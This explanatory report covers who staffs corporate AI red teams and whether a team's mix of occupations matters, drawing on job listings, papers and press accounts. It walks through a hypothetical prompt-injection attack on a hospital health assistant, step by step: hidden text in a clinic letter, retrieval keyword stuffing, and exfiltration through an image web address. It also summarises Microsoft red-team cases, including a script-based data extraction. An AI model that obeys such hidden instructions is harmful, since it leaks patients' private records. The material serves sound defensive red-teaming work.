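# Who Works on Corporate AI Red Teams, and Whether Team Composition Matters

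## What corporate AI red teams do and which occupations they draw on

An AI red team is a group of people who try to make an artificial intelligence system fail or cause harm so that its developer can fix the fault. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and other technology companies employ such teams and also pay outsiders to do similar work. A team might spend a week trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent, or to trick an email assistant into forwarding a stranger's mail. The testers write up what worked, and the product's engineers then change the model or the software around it, or decide that the company can accept the risk.

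The testers come from largely unrelated occupations. Some used to break into banks' computer networks for a living, and others are biologists. A team's composition is its mix of occupations, skills, languages and backgrounds, and people in the field disagree about how much it matters.

### Military and cybersecurity origins

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red team" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian troops and red pieces for the enemy. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces it instead to the American military during the Cold War, when red meant the Soviet Union. In both accounts, an army assigns some of its own people to think and act as the enemy would, because the officers who wrote a plan are badly placed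 to see its flaws. After the intelligence failures of the early 2000s, the Pentagon set up a school at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, to teach officers to challenge their own side's assumptions.

Computer security borrowed the idea. The US National Security Agency used red teams from the 1980s to test classified systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" of experts for the same purpose. With the owner's permission, a security red team breaks in by any route a real intruder might use, such as a deceptive email or an unlocked door, and reports how it got in. Microsoft's AI red team began in 2019 as an extension of this work. According to CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026), its members attacked machine learning systems the same way security staff attacked other systems, and worried mainly about whether data stayed secret, unaltered and available.

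After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the term "red teaming" spread far beyond security departments. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 defined AI red teaming and required developers of the most powerful models to share their test results with the government; President Trump later revoked it. Gillespie and colleagues note that there is still no agreed boundary between red teaming and related practices, such as penetration testing (an authorised break-in with a set target) or bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws). Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI companies have narrowed the idea. The military exercise questioned a plan before anyone carried it out, whereas AI companies mostly attack models that already exist. This criticism seems fair for most of the work that companies advertise, though there are exceptions, including one described below.

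### How testing an AI system differs from testing ordinary software

Testers can usually reproduce a flaw in ordinary software on demand, but a language model chooses its words partly by chance, so an attack that works once may fail on the next try. Dane Sherrets of HackerOne, a company that arranges for outside hackers to test its clients' systems, told CSO Online that an attack might work one time in 100, or ten times, or 90. If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of working, a tester needs about 300 tries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the attack succeed at least once. Users of a popular product may still trigger a failure that testers missed, because together they may type the same question thousands of times a day.

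AI red teams often report an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that produce the unwanted behaviour. A person or another model has to judge whether each attempt succeeded. A hacker who opens a password file knows the attack worked, but judging whether a paragraph of medical advice would hurt a patient takes medical knowledge. The question of who is on the team therefore arises in scoring attacks as well as devising them.

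Microsoft's AI red team has also widened the range of attackers it imitates. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded the team, told CSO Online that in 2019 he would have described his job as imitating hostile states. His staff now also imitate what they call "a teenager with a potty mouth", because curious users with no training discovered many of the best-known ways to get a model to break its safety rules (jailbreaks).

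Some failures involve no attacker. Air Canada's customer service chatbot told a passenger about a bereavement refund that did not exist, the passenger relied on that information, and the airline was held responsible. Sherrets also compares the model to a car's engine and says testers should examine the whole car, meaning the model together with the databases, payment systems and other software the company has connected to it.

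### One product and its unrelated faults

A single product can have very different kinds of faults. For example, a hospital group might give its patients a health assistant that runs on a language model. The assistant could read a patient's record, including letters from other clinics, and could message the clinic, the pharmacy and the patient's named contacts.

Strangers write some of the letters in the record, so their text can reach the model. The assistant discusses medicines and can give wrong information about them. Patients confide in it late at night, in a dozen languages. Faults in these areas are unrelated; for example, fixing the messaging permissions does not correct a wrong dose.

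Majumdar and colleagues would have technical staff look for weaknesses in the model, policy experts for conflicts with regulation, ethicists for clashes of values, and specialists in a field for effects in the real world. This is their judgement, and they report no measurements to support it. The pairings of occupation and fault that follow are also judgements, based on what each job involves. Some people fit more than one category.

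An offensive security engineer breaks into computer systems with the owner's permission. Anthropic's job listing *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026) is for someone to attack the company's products as a capable criminal would, combining several small weaknesses into one complete attack. The job also covers payment fraud and account manipulation. Google DeepMind's *Senior Security Engineer, Agentic Red Team, DeepMind* (2026) focuses on agents, which are AI systems that use tools and take actions. The engineer works with product builders during design, which is close to what Majumdar and colleagues want, and turns each discovery made by hand into an automatic test for later versions.

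Such an engineer would test the health assistant by starting with the incoming letters. One letter could contain white text on a white background telling the assistant to forward the patient's latest results to an outside address. If the assistant complies, the engineer has found a prompt injection, in which an AI system follows instructions hidden in material it reads as if its user had given them. But the same engineer might miss an error in a fluent paragraph about tablets.

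Machine learning researchers study the model itself and run experiments on it. Microsoft's *AI Security Researcher II* (2026) describes a job framing research questions about how agents fail and designing tests to answer them. OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research* includes building worst-case demonstrations and finding out why safety measures break. A researcher might run 50,000 automated conversations with the health assistant and find that it follows its rule against altering doses in short exchanges but breaks it a few times in a thousand when the record runs to hundreds of pages. Someone testing by hand would probably miss this. But such an experiment measures only what its designer chose to measure, so a reply that left the dose alone but scared the patient into not taking the drug at all would pass.

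Subject specialists bring knowledge of a field such as medicine, biology or law, and may have no skill in attacking software. The clearest example is OpenAI's *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist*, for which the company wants at least eight years of technical experience with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. The specialist shapes the test questions, judges how serious a finding is and reviews what outside researchers submit to OpenAI's biology bounty programme. The hospital group would want a pharmacist. Patients with arthritis take the drug methotrexate once a week, and taking it daily can kill them. If the assistant is asked for a simpler timetable and lists methotrexate for every morning, a pharmacist will see the danger at once, but most other testers would miss it. Pharmacists would probably miss errors that occur when a patient misspells a drug's name, because they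 spell the names correctly themselves.

Social scientists, including psychologists, study how people behave with one another and with machines. Microsoft added a psychologist to its red team as the team's work widened after GPT-4 appeared. Pete Bryan, the team's technical lead, told CSO Online that it needs people who think about psychosocial harm and the spread of misinformation. For example, a patient might ask the health assistant about tightness in her chest every night for six weeks, and over that time stop mentioning the symptom to her doctor. Each reply might be calm and defensible when read alone, so a tester who scores replies one at a time would miss the problem. A psychologist who follows the whole exchange would see it, but would be much less likely to notice that a small change to a web address opens another patient's record.

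A linguist knows how meaning shifts between languages, dialects and settings. For example, a Spanish speaker may write to the assistant that her son is *intoxicado*, meaning that something he ate or drank has made him ill. If the assistant's message to the clinic describes him as intoxicated, the nurse may assume he is drunk and tell him to sleep it off. Testers who work only in English would never find this error, and Majumdar and colleagues report that most testing is in English. However, a linguist can miss bad advice that has been translated accurately.

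Contracted testers are people or firms that a company pays to test its system without employing them. Their skills vary, since the term covers a security consultancy, a doctor on a two-week engagement and an office of vendor staff following instructions. In Google's *Technical Analyst, Content Adversarial Red Team*, an older listing, the analyst's duties include writing up testing approaches "as instructions to vendor teams", so people outside Google did at least some of the hands-on testing. An outsider brings no assumptions about how the health assistant is supposed to work. The hospital's own testers may always use neat made-up records with one next of kin, while a contractor might enter a former husband who is still on the contact list and find that the assistant sends him the result of a pregnancy test. Contractors miss faults in whatever the contract leaves out. If they have access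 only to a practice copy of the assistant, they won't find a fault in its link to the pharmacy's live system.

Companies recruit crowdworkers through online marketplaces and pay them by the task or the hour. Most have no specialist training. Gillespie and colleagues describe an early Anthropic project in which several hundred crowdworkers tried to make a chatbot behave badly and then judged whether its replies were harmful. Hundreds of people testing the health assistant from home will ask questions that specialists tend not to write, such as ones about "the little white heart pill" or their mother's tablets, and one of them will discover that the assistant uses a daughter's record to answer a question about her mother. However, a crowdworker who also judges the replies would very likely approve the methotrexate timetable. Members of the public sometimes do similar work unpaid, as more than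 2,000 volunteers did in 2023 at DEF CON, a large hacking conference.

### What the companies advertise for

Job advertisements describe these occupations more concretely than company announcements do, because a company that wants to fill a post has to describe the work. OpenAI and Anthropic list red-team posts on their own careers pages, and Meta has had at least one on its site. The advertisements for Microsoft, Google and NVIDIA are copies on job boards. Together these sources provide fewer than twenty advertisements, most from 2025 and 2026 and some undated, which is too few to support any claim about a trend.

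The companies divide the work differently. Microsoft's *Security Researcher II* (2025) and other listings describe its AI red team as a mix of red teamers, machine learning researchers, safety and responsible-AI experts and software developers. Its listing for a senior post, *Principal AI Security and Safety Researcher* (2025), includes nuclear physics, and biology or chemistry with an applied background, among the relevant degree subjects.

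Google divides AI red teaming among several teams. Its Content Adversarial Red Team looks for harmful content and interactions, and works with other red teams that cover privacy and security (Google, *Manager, Content Adversarial Red Team*, 2026). Applicants for the team's analyst role may come from policy, data analysis, or trust and safety, the department that handles abuse of a company's products. The role's duties include exposure to graphic or upsetting material (Google, *Associate Principal Analyst, Content Adversarial Red Team*, 2026). A separate group, which hires software engineers, simulates attacks on the machine learning in Google's products (Google, *Software Engineer, Adversarial ML, Red Team*, 2026).

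The table lists these with OpenAI's *Red Team Specialist* for cybersecurity, NVIDIA's *Senior AI Safety Red Teamer* and Meta's *AI Research Scientist, Generative AI Red Teaming*. Pay is the annual US salary, excluding shares and bonuses, and a dash means the detail is not known.

| Employer and post | Skills and experience | Degree | Clearance or screening | Human languages | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
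| Microsoft, security researcher | 2+ years in AI research, red teaming, penetration testing or similar | Bachelor's, or 3+ years' experience | Background check, repeated every two years | None named | $100,600–$199,000 |
| Google, content red team analyst | 7 years in data analysis, trust and safety, policy, cybersecurity or similar | Bachelor's or equivalent experience | None named | None named | $141,000–$206,000 |
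| Google, machine learning red team engineer | 2 years of software development, 1 year of machine learning | Bachelor's or equivalent experience; PhD preferred | None named | English | $147,000–$211,000 |
| Google DeepMind, agentic red team engineer | 5 years in red teaming, offensive security or adversarial machine learning | Bachelor's or equivalent experience | None named | English | $174,000–$253,000 |
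| OpenAI, biosafety specialist | 8+ years of technical work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards | Scientific or technical background | Background check | None named | $158,400–$320,000 |
| OpenAI, cyber specialist | Depth in cybersecurity or model evaluation, some grasp of the other, coding | None named | Background check | None named | $198,000–$320,000 |
| Anthropic, red team engineer | Penetration testing or similar, jailbreaking, a public body of work | Bachelor's or equivalent experience | None named | None named | $320,000–$405,000 |
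| NVIDIA, *Senior AI Safety Red Teamer* | 5+ years in AI safety or security and offensive cybersecurity, Python | Bachelor's or master's, or equivalent experience | – | – | – |
| Meta, red teaming research scientist | Peer-reviewed publications, 1+ year of work after the PhD | PhD | – | – | – |

Most of these posts accept experience in place of a degree, with the exception of Meta's research post. Anthropic values public work, such as published reports of flaws the applicant has found in other companies' software. No company whose screening rules are known requires testers to already hold a government security clearance. Microsoft comes closest, because its recruits must be able to pass any screening that the company, its customers or a government requires. The listings rarely mention human languages, although Google states a preference for people proficient in several in its undated listing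 for a *Senior Content Adversarial Red Team Analyst*.

The salaries are hard to compare because the grades differ, so they shouldn't be used to rank the occupations. OpenAI offered $295,000 to $445,000 for its misalignment researcher in April 2026, and the range for Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)* is $320,000 to $850,000. OpenAI's two specialist posts are slightly easier to compare because they are in the same department. Their salary ranges have the same maximum, but the biosafety range starts about $40,000 lower.

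The phrase "red team" in a job title can also refer to different activities. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team is a research group inside the company's policy organisation. Its members measure what models can do in cybersecurity, build tools that find and repair vulnerabilities, and prepare demonstrations for policymakers. The Safeguards engineer in the table, by contrast, attacks Anthropic's own products. OpenAI's cyber specialist does some of each, testing whether safeguards hold and how much a model would help a real attacker. The team in Meta's *Research Engineer, Preparedness* (2026) does internal red teaming but also builds evaluations and safeguards.

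None of the advertisements has "psychologist", "social scientist" or "linguist" in the job title. But advertisements are a poor guide to who is on the teams, since Microsoft employs both a psychologist and a linguist. A company that needs one linguist advertises once, if at all, and may find one in another department or hire one on contract.

### What companies disclose about their teams

Most other information about staffing also comes from the companies. Gillespie and colleagues, who work at Microsoft Research but state that they used no inside information about Microsoft, observe that the little the public knows has come from the industry's promotional material. Outside researchers have few chances to study a commercial red team, and confidentiality agreements may prevent its members from talking. In a typical example, Fabian, Google's director of red teaming, and Rosenblatt, an editor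 at Google Cloud, describe the company's team in *How Google Does It* (2026). CSO Online is independent, but it based its description of Microsoft's red team staff on interviews with two of the team's leaders.

These accounts are mostly anecdotal. In SC Media, Microsoft describes its own team as including members fluent in 17 languages, from Flemish to Telugu, experts in neuroscience, bioweapons and social psychology, and some people who never finished college. It adds that 95 per cent of the team speaks more than one language, but doesn't give the team's size in that passage. Taken literally, the percentage implies at least 19 people, since 18 out of 19 is the smallest team in which the share rounds to 95, but it sets no upper limit. Siva Kumar's list of a psychologist, a linguist and a bioweapons specialist also comes without a total, so it doesn't show what share of the team each specialty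 makes up.

Companies also have reason to mention unusual hires, who attract more press coverage than another penetration tester would. Readers learn that a neuroscientist is on the team, but not how many hours she spends testing, which products she sees or whether her findings have ever delayed a launch. Critics of the companies don't give numbers either. Majumdar and colleagues state, citing other work, that most employees who do red teaming have limited proficiency in linguistic, sociocultural, historical, legal or ethical matters. Gillespie and colleagues write only that such employees "may have little training" in them. The public record better supports the weaker claim.

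## The view that security and machine learning expertise should form the core

Google and NVIDIA have built their AI red teams mainly from people who know how to break into computer systems and people who know how machine learning works. The argument for this mix is that a red team should be able to do what a real attacker would. A thief who wants a hospital's patient records will trick the chatbot or guess an administrator's password, whichever is easier, so a team that imitates him has to be able to do both, and to combine them. On this view, specialists in medicine, language or psychology still matter, but they work in other teams or advise the red team when needed.

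### Google's team in 2023 and 2026

Fabian and Rosenblatt, writing in March 2026, call it critical to combine classic security skills with AI expertise whenever possible. Google has a conventional red team, which has attacked the company's own systems for more than a decade, and a dedicated AI red team. The two often work together because some attacks on AI require access to internal systems. For instance, an attacker may need access to the machines that hold a model's training data before they can slip false examples into it. In such an exercise, the conventional team might break into an internal system and move from there towards the training machines, where the AI red team takes over.

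Google's AI red team also gets ideas from the company's threat intelligence staff, who track real attackers, and from Google DeepMind's research. Its findings about content abuse come from the Trust and Safety team, which does its own red teaming. So Google has people who look for hateful or dangerous output, but they are not part of the AI red team.

Fabian and Rosenblatt tell other companies' security staff not to be afraid of AI. They say many attacks, including prompt injection, "don't require a PhD in CS and Math", and they think the most important asset is an attacker's mindset, which most red teams already have. They compare attacking a model to social engineering (deceiving people into giving up access) because the tester persuades the model instead of exploiting a mistake in its code. This comparison supports hiring experienced intruders, who already practise deception, but it also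 suggests that some good attackers, like the curious users whom Microsoft's team now imitates, need no technical training.

Google described the team similarly in July 2023, as a group close to the conventional red team but with added AI expertise. The team used the same kinds of intelligence, including Trust and Safety's findings. The list of attacks was also the same: prompt attacks, extraction of training data, backdoors, inputs that fool a model, poisoned training data and theft.

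The advice to other companies has changed. Fabian and Crisp (2023), in *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role*, called conventional red teams a good starting point but warned that attacks on AI "quickly become complex" and benefit from AI specialists. In 2026 Fabian, who worked on both accounts, put more weight on what security staff can already do. The two positions are compatible because some attacks, such as hiding an instruction in an email, are much easier than others, such as extracting training data. The products had also changed: one example in 2023 was a student who tricks a grammar checker into marking every sentence correct, while the 2026 account mentions agents that can unlock a user's front door.

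Neither account gives the team's size or the number of people from each occupation. The best public detail is in *AI red teaming tradecraft*, a set of slides by Brunner, Fabian and colleagues for the 2023 DEF CON conference. Fabian had been a penetration tester. Brunner had researched attacks on machine learning systems whose inner workings the attacker can't see. Rodriguez led DeepMind's team and had helped lead AI red teams for the US Department of Defense. Hodkinson managed safety and security programmes and focused on AI ethics. Their backgrounds fit Google's description, though four speakers aren't a representative sample of a department.

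In the slides, Brunner and colleagues also say they think a conventional red team without AI specialists may be enough for a company that only uses a model through a programming interface. If the company builds a model into a product, they recommend conventional red teaming, machine learning red teaming and separate tests of the model for harmful output.

### NVIDIA's security staff and data scientists

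In an undated introduction, NVIDIA describes its AI red team as a mix of offensive security professionals and data scientists. It considers security staff well placed to find ordinary technical flaws, machine learning researchers to find weaknesses in models, and responsible-AI teams to examine harm and abuse. It prefers to have all these skills on the same team or on neighbouring ones so that people learn from one another. NVIDIA reports that its conventional red teamers have contributed to academic papers and that its data scientists have been credited with finding software flaws listed in the public catalogue that security staff use.

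Some members have backgrounds in both security and machine learning. Becca Lynch is an offensive security researcher with a master's degree in data science who previously used machine learning to spot unusual activity at Duo Security, according to the NVIDIA biography *Becca Lynch*. Joseph Lucas, who writes posts about the team's work, served at US Cyber Command and has degrees in mathematics and computer science, according to NVIDIA's *Joseph Lucas*. Will Pearce was a security consultant, then led a machine learning red team at Microsoft before joining NVIDIA's, according to NVIDIA's *Will Pearce*. He has since left and co-founded a company that builds practice ranges for AI security, according to AI Village's *Leadership Team*.

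Lynch and Lucas each list a master's degree as their highest qualification, and Pearce's biography mentions no degree. This fits Fabian and Rosenblatt's remark about doctorates. But NVIDIA's biographies cover people who publish and speak at conferences, and colleagues who do neither may have different backgrounds.

### How a hidden instruction becomes a data breach

AI agents strengthen the case for security skills because they can open files, send messages and run programs as well as write text. Fabian and Rosenblatt report that the vast majority of AI security problems appear only after a company has built the model into a product and given it the ability to act. Pete Bryan of Microsoft told CSO Online that agents are pushing conventional and AI red teams together. At Microsoft the two remain separate organisations but cooperate increasingly closely. NVIDIA's *AI Red Team* page lists posts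 its team published in October and November 2025, including one on attacks against AI coding assistants and another on the dangers of agents that run code.

The clinic letter with a hidden instruction for the health assistant shows which skills such an attack needs. Suppose the attacker now wants the test results of as many patients as possible.

1. The attacker needs a place where a stranger's text enters the system. Letters from other clinics will do if the hospital accepts them by email and files them without checking the sender. Security engineers are used to mapping everything that feeds into a system, so they would probably find this route.
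2. The letter has to reach the model. The assistant may not read the whole record each time, but search it for passages that resemble the patient's question. The attacker therefore fills the letter with phrases such as "blood test" and "my results". A machine learning specialist who knows how these searches rank text can do this more reliably.
3. The model has to follow the hidden instruction. It receives the hospital's rules, the patient's question and the letter as one run of text, and can't reliably separate orders from information. Finding wording that works takes patience and some feel for how models respond. Measuring how often it works takes statistics.
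4. The assistant has to have access to something worth stealing. If it opens the records system with the patient's own permissions, the attacker gets one person's results. If it uses a single account that can read every record, one letter might expose thousands of people. Checking permissions is ordinary security work.
5. The results have to leave the hospital. If the assistant can message only known contacts, the attacker might make it display a picture from an outside server, with the results written into the picture's web address. The patient's browser then requests the picture and delivers the results along with the request. A web security specialist would know to try this.
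6. The attack has to escape notice for long enough to succeed. A red team with experience of how defenders work can check whether the hospital's monitoring would have caught it. Google's red teamers keep a detailed log of each exercise so that the defending staff can see afterwards what they missed.

Machine learning knowledge matters most for getting the letter in front of the model and making the model follow the instruction in it. The rest of the attack is mostly security work. A tester without security skills might stop once the model followed the instruction, and the hospital might dismiss the finding as a curiosity. A security engineer could go on to show test results arriving on an outside server.

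Even if the hidden instruction worked only once in 20 attempts, an attacker who got a letter into 1,000 patients' records could steal the results of about 50 of them. This assumes that each patient asked one question that brought up the letter and that nothing else stopped the attack.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack of this kind by Microsoft's red team. The testers first used prompts in languages with little training text to reveal the names of internal software functions. They then used a hidden instruction to make the system write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. They wrote the injections by hand, and the attack worked because they understood the whole system.

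The repairs need security skills too. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that current techniques can reduce the risk of prompt injection but can't eliminate it. A developer should assume that a model which reads untrusted text may produce any output, including any private information it can access. Retraining the health assistant to ignore suspicious letters would therefore only reduce the risk. The hospital would do better to limit which records the assistant can open, block pictures from outside servers and make the patient approve each message. These are familiar security measures, and the need for them may be the best argument for having security engineers at the centre of the team.

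### A video application and its outdated component

In one of Microsoft's cases, the testers broke into an AI product without attacking its model. The product processed video and used an old version of FFmpeg, a free program that many applications use to handle video files. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the testers first scanned the services the application relied on. They then made and uploaded a malicious playlist file, a kind of file that normally lists the web addresses of a video's segments.

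The old version of FFmpeg had a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets an outsider make a company's server send requests for him, including to internal addresses he can't reach himself. The testers watched the application's replies for details of internal systems, and an attacker might have been able to use the flaw to gain greater privileges. The product's engineers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment with no access to network resources.

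A psychologist or a pharmacist would almost certainly have missed this flaw, and a machine learning researcher could have missed it too, even after months of work on the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues mention another flaw that was not in the model itself. Outside researchers reconstructed encrypted replies from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot by measuring the lengths of the pieces of text as they travelled over the network.

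Such cases show that an AI red team needs someone who can find ordinary software flaws, or close access to someone who can, but they don't show that these flaws are the most common. Microsoft's red team had completed more than 80 operations by October 2024, and its staff chose five to describe. The other four concerned illegal content, automated scams, replies to users in distress and gender stereotypes in generated pictures. Fabian and Crisp predicted in 2023 that most attacks on AI systems would be "run-of-the-mill" cyber threats. But three years later Fabian and Rosenblatt still described real attacks on AI as rare, so there is little data to test the prediction.

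### The Software Engineering Institute's comparison

Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, a research centre funded by the US government, compared AI red teaming with conventional, or cyber, red teaming in a 2025 report, *What Can Generative AI Red-Teaming Learn from Cyber Red-Teaming?* Its researchers reviewed 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), a later position paper, summarises the results and describes two communities with separate researchers, conferences and resources. Six of the report's seven authors also worked on it.

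The skills described in the AI and cyber papers hardly overlapped. All the AI papers, but none of the cyber papers, described attacks on an AI component. None of the AI papers covered planning before the test, scanning, analysing vulnerabilities or exploiting ordinary software. The comparison is therefore evidence against relying on security staff who know nothing about AI, as well as against relying on AI researchers who know nothing about security.

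According to Adversa AI's second-hand summary, *What Can Generative AI Red Teaming Learn from Cyber Red Teaming*, 93 of the 99 AI papers dealt only with direct attacks through the prompt, and just 5 per cent examined the databases that models search. These figures warrant caution because the same summary also puts the share of jailbreaking at 85 per cent, although 93 out of 99 is 94 per cent. Adversa AI also sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in the research gap the figures suggest.

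Sinha and colleagues recommend either adding AI experts to a cyber red team or adding security experts to an AI red team. They also want clearer roles. The system's owner should agree the scope and the likely attackers with the red team beforehand, and should protect testers who act in good faith from legal trouble. The red team has to demonstrate each flaw, argue fairly for how serious it is, and then work with the owner on a repair. In *AI Red Teaming*, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, similarly urges AI evaluators to build on what the software security community has learned.

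The review covers published papers, which limits what it can show about companies. Academics have more reason to write about a new way to fool a model than about scanning a network. A company's red team may do a lot of planning and scanning without publishing anything about it. A count of papers also can't show that mixed teams find more serious flaws than other teams.

Some critics think AI differs too much from ordinary software for security methods to fit, and fear that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing fast. Sinha and colleagues also respond to this objection, arguing that attackers take the easiest path, whether through AI or ordinary software. Their argument is convincing for theft and sabotage, but it doesn't apply when a patient asks an innocent question and gets dangerous advice, because there is no attacker.

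### What security staff may not recognise

The main objection to a security-led team is that its members may lack linguistic, social or clinical knowledge. Even NVIDIA describes harm and abuse scenarios as "foreign to many information security practitioners". Bullwinkel and colleagues report that Microsoft's red teamers have had to call in subject specialists in several operations because neither the team nor a language model could judge how risky an answer was. Microsoft has since widened the range of expertise on its team.

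Part of the disagreement is about what "red teaming" means. Fabian and Crisp use the term for imitating an attacker who pursues a particular goal from start to finish. They call the search for prompts that produce bad output "adversarial testing", and expect the engineers who build a product to do much of it. *What Does AI Red Teaming Actually Mean*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, makes a similar distinction and cites experts who liken prompt hacking to stress testing. If red teaming means imitating an intruder, security staff are the obvious people to lead it. But a company that adopts this definition still needs someone to check outputs such as medical advice.

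Supporters of the security-led team argue that other people can supply the expertise it lacks. Sinha and colleagues suggest that red teams consult psychologists or sociologists about psychosocial harm, and chemists or virologists about weapons. This is cheaper than employing every kind of specialist, and a hospital group with one chatbot has little need for a full-time virologist. Majumdar and colleagues, who also want AI red teams to learn more from cybersecurity, think that legal, management and risk staff can take part.

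Consulting specialists works well when the red team recognises the gaps in its own knowledge. The hospital's security engineers would realise that they can't judge a dose and would ring a pharmacist. They would be much less likely to ring a linguist about *intoxicado*, because "intoxicated" looks like a correct translation. Google's arrangement handles this problem better, since its Trust and Safety staff run their own tests without waiting to be consulted. But Google gives no example of a Trust and Safety finding that changed what the AI red team did, so outsiders can't tell how well the arrangement works.

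Separate teams could still miss a fault that takes both kinds of knowledge to find. Suppose the hidden instruction in the clinic's letter makes the health assistant list methotrexate as a drug to take every morning. No data leaves the hospital, so a security engineer looking for stolen records may never try this attack. The pharmacist knows that a daily dose can kill, but probably wouldn't think of hiding an instruction in a letter. One would have to ask the other about the worst harm such a letter could do.

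## The view that a company's own team should span many disciplines

Putting an engineer and a pharmacist on the same team can make it easier for them to share what they find. Microsoft's AI red team is the best-documented example. It looks for both security flaws and harm to users, and some of its members trained in fields that have little to do with computers. In Ray's *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, a 2024 article on Microsoft's website, Siva Kumar describes security and AI safety as aspects of the same thing. He wants one group to look at all of a system's risks before customers use it. Google instead divides this work between its AI red team and its Trust and Safety staff.

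A mixed team also brings specialists in earlier. A specialist consulted at the end of a test sees only the replies to questions the engineers thought to ask. For example, a pharmacist might approve 200 of the health assistant's answers about doses, even though nobody had asked it for a simpler dosing timetable. If she had helped plan the test, she could have suggested that question.

### How Microsoft's team changed

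CSO Online reported on 10 June 2026 that the team launched in 2019, but Siva Kumar and several Microsoft publications give 2018, which is probably right. Accounts of the first members also differ. In August 2023 Microsoft described the team it set up in 2018 as "a group of interdisciplinary experts". A year later Ray wrote that Siva Kumar had followed the traditional model and brought together cybersecurity experts. Ray's account fits better with Siva Kumar's memory of a job that consisted of imitating hostile states. The 2023 description may reflect what the team had become by then.

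Microsoft's early team divided its work by technical skill. According to Tech Brew's *How Microsoft and Google use AI red teams to stress test* (2022), a member who focused on security might look for flaws in open-source software while colleagues attacked the same system from other angles. A board of executives from different parts of Microsoft oversaw the team. Projects at Microsoft and Google typically took between six weeks and three months.

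Meanwhile, Forough Poursabzi was leading researchers from across Microsoft who studied whether generative AI could harm people, either because someone intended harm or because developers had overlooked a fault in the model. Ray reports that the two groups combined, then added a neuroscientist, a linguist, a national security specialist and others. So some of the team's range of expertise came from people Microsoft already employed. Poursabzi still belonged to a separate ethics team in 2024, which suggests that the groups worked closely together but didn't fully merge.

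GPT-4 forced a bigger change. Siva Kumar's team had access to the model before ChatGPT's public release in November 2022. In *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team*, an April 2025 column in SC Media, he recalls that its tools, catalogue of failures and methods all stopped working, and that the team essentially had to start again.

He doesn't explain exactly why, but a possible reason is that software could carry out the older attacks without human help. In one well-known demonstration, researchers changed a picture of a panda too slightly for a person to notice, and an image recognition system labelled it a gibbon. A program can search for such changes on its own because it can check after every attempt whether the label has changed. A chatbot's answer may be a whole paragraph, and no label shows whether it would mislead a patient, so the team needed people who could judge the answer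 as well as different software.

Bing Chat, which Microsoft released in early 2023, was an early test of the wider approach. Microsoft reports that dozens of security and responsible-AI experts from across the company spent hundreds of hours looking for problems before the release. They tested the whole search product and considered what might happen to ordinary users as well as what attackers might do. If "hundreds of hours" is the total, at least 24 people shared fewer than 1,000 hours, which averages less than 42 hours each. That is at most about one working week, so most of these experts were probably temporarily assigned from other jobs.

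Microsoft's staff have since described the permanent team several times. Siva Kumar's list in El País' *Neurocientíficos, militares y hasta un preso* (2026) includes someone who had been in prison. The table gives the main descriptions, and a dash means the account gives no figure.

| Date | Account | Backgrounds mentioned | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Ray | Cybersecurity, responsible AI, a neuroscientist, a linguist, a national security specialist | 17 |
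| April 2025 | SC Media | Security engineering, neuroscience, bioweapons, social psychology, military service, prison | 17; 95% of the team speaks more than one |
| March 2026 | El País | Neuroscientists, linguists, national security and cybersecurity specialists, military veterans, one former prisoner | 17, and some dialects |
| June 2026 | CSO Online | A psychologist, a linguist, a bioweapons specialist | – |

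### Subject expertise, cultural competence and emotional intelligence

Bullwinkel and colleagues justify this mix by arguing that although software can write prompts, run attacks and score replies, people still have to supply subject expertise, an understanding of other cultures, and emotional intelligence.

Subject expertise matters most when testers have to judge an answer. In a summary of the paper from January 2025, Microsoft explains that a language model can recognise hate speech or explicit sexual content, but is less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. Siva Kumar gives the example of a recipe for turning botulinum toxin into an aerosol. If a model answered such a request with a page of confident instructions, an engineer could see that it should have refused, but couldn't tell whether the instructions would work. The company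 may have to stop the release if they would, but the fault is less urgent if they are nonsense. A team without a specialist could spend weeks on nonsense while missing a shorter and more accurate answer elsewhere.

Developers train and test language models mainly in English, so Microsoft wants red teams to allow for differences between languages and to reconsider what counts as harm in different political and cultural settings. One of two Korean examples that Siva Kumar gave reporters in July 2026 was fraud involving *jeonse*, according to *GPT 해킹 사건은 '라이트 형제' 순간…전세 사기에 AI 악용될 수도*, from the South Korean broadcaster SBS News. In a *jeonse* lease, the tenant gives the landlord a very large deposit instead of paying monthly rent, and gets it back at the end.

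A landlord who has borrowed heavily against the flat can take such a deposit with no means of repaying it. If he asked a chatbot to draft a message reassuring the tenant that her money was safe, a tester in Seattle might see a routine letter, while one who had rented a flat in Seoul would want to know about the landlord's debts. Siva Kumar's other example was a request for help switching off the sound that phones in South Korea must make when they take a photograph. The rule is meant to deter secret photography, so a request that looks trivial in most countries could come from someone there who wants to photograph people secretly.

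In both examples the tester needs local knowledge more than fluency. Someone who learned Korean from her parents in California could translate the landlord's message accurately and still fail to recognize the fraud.

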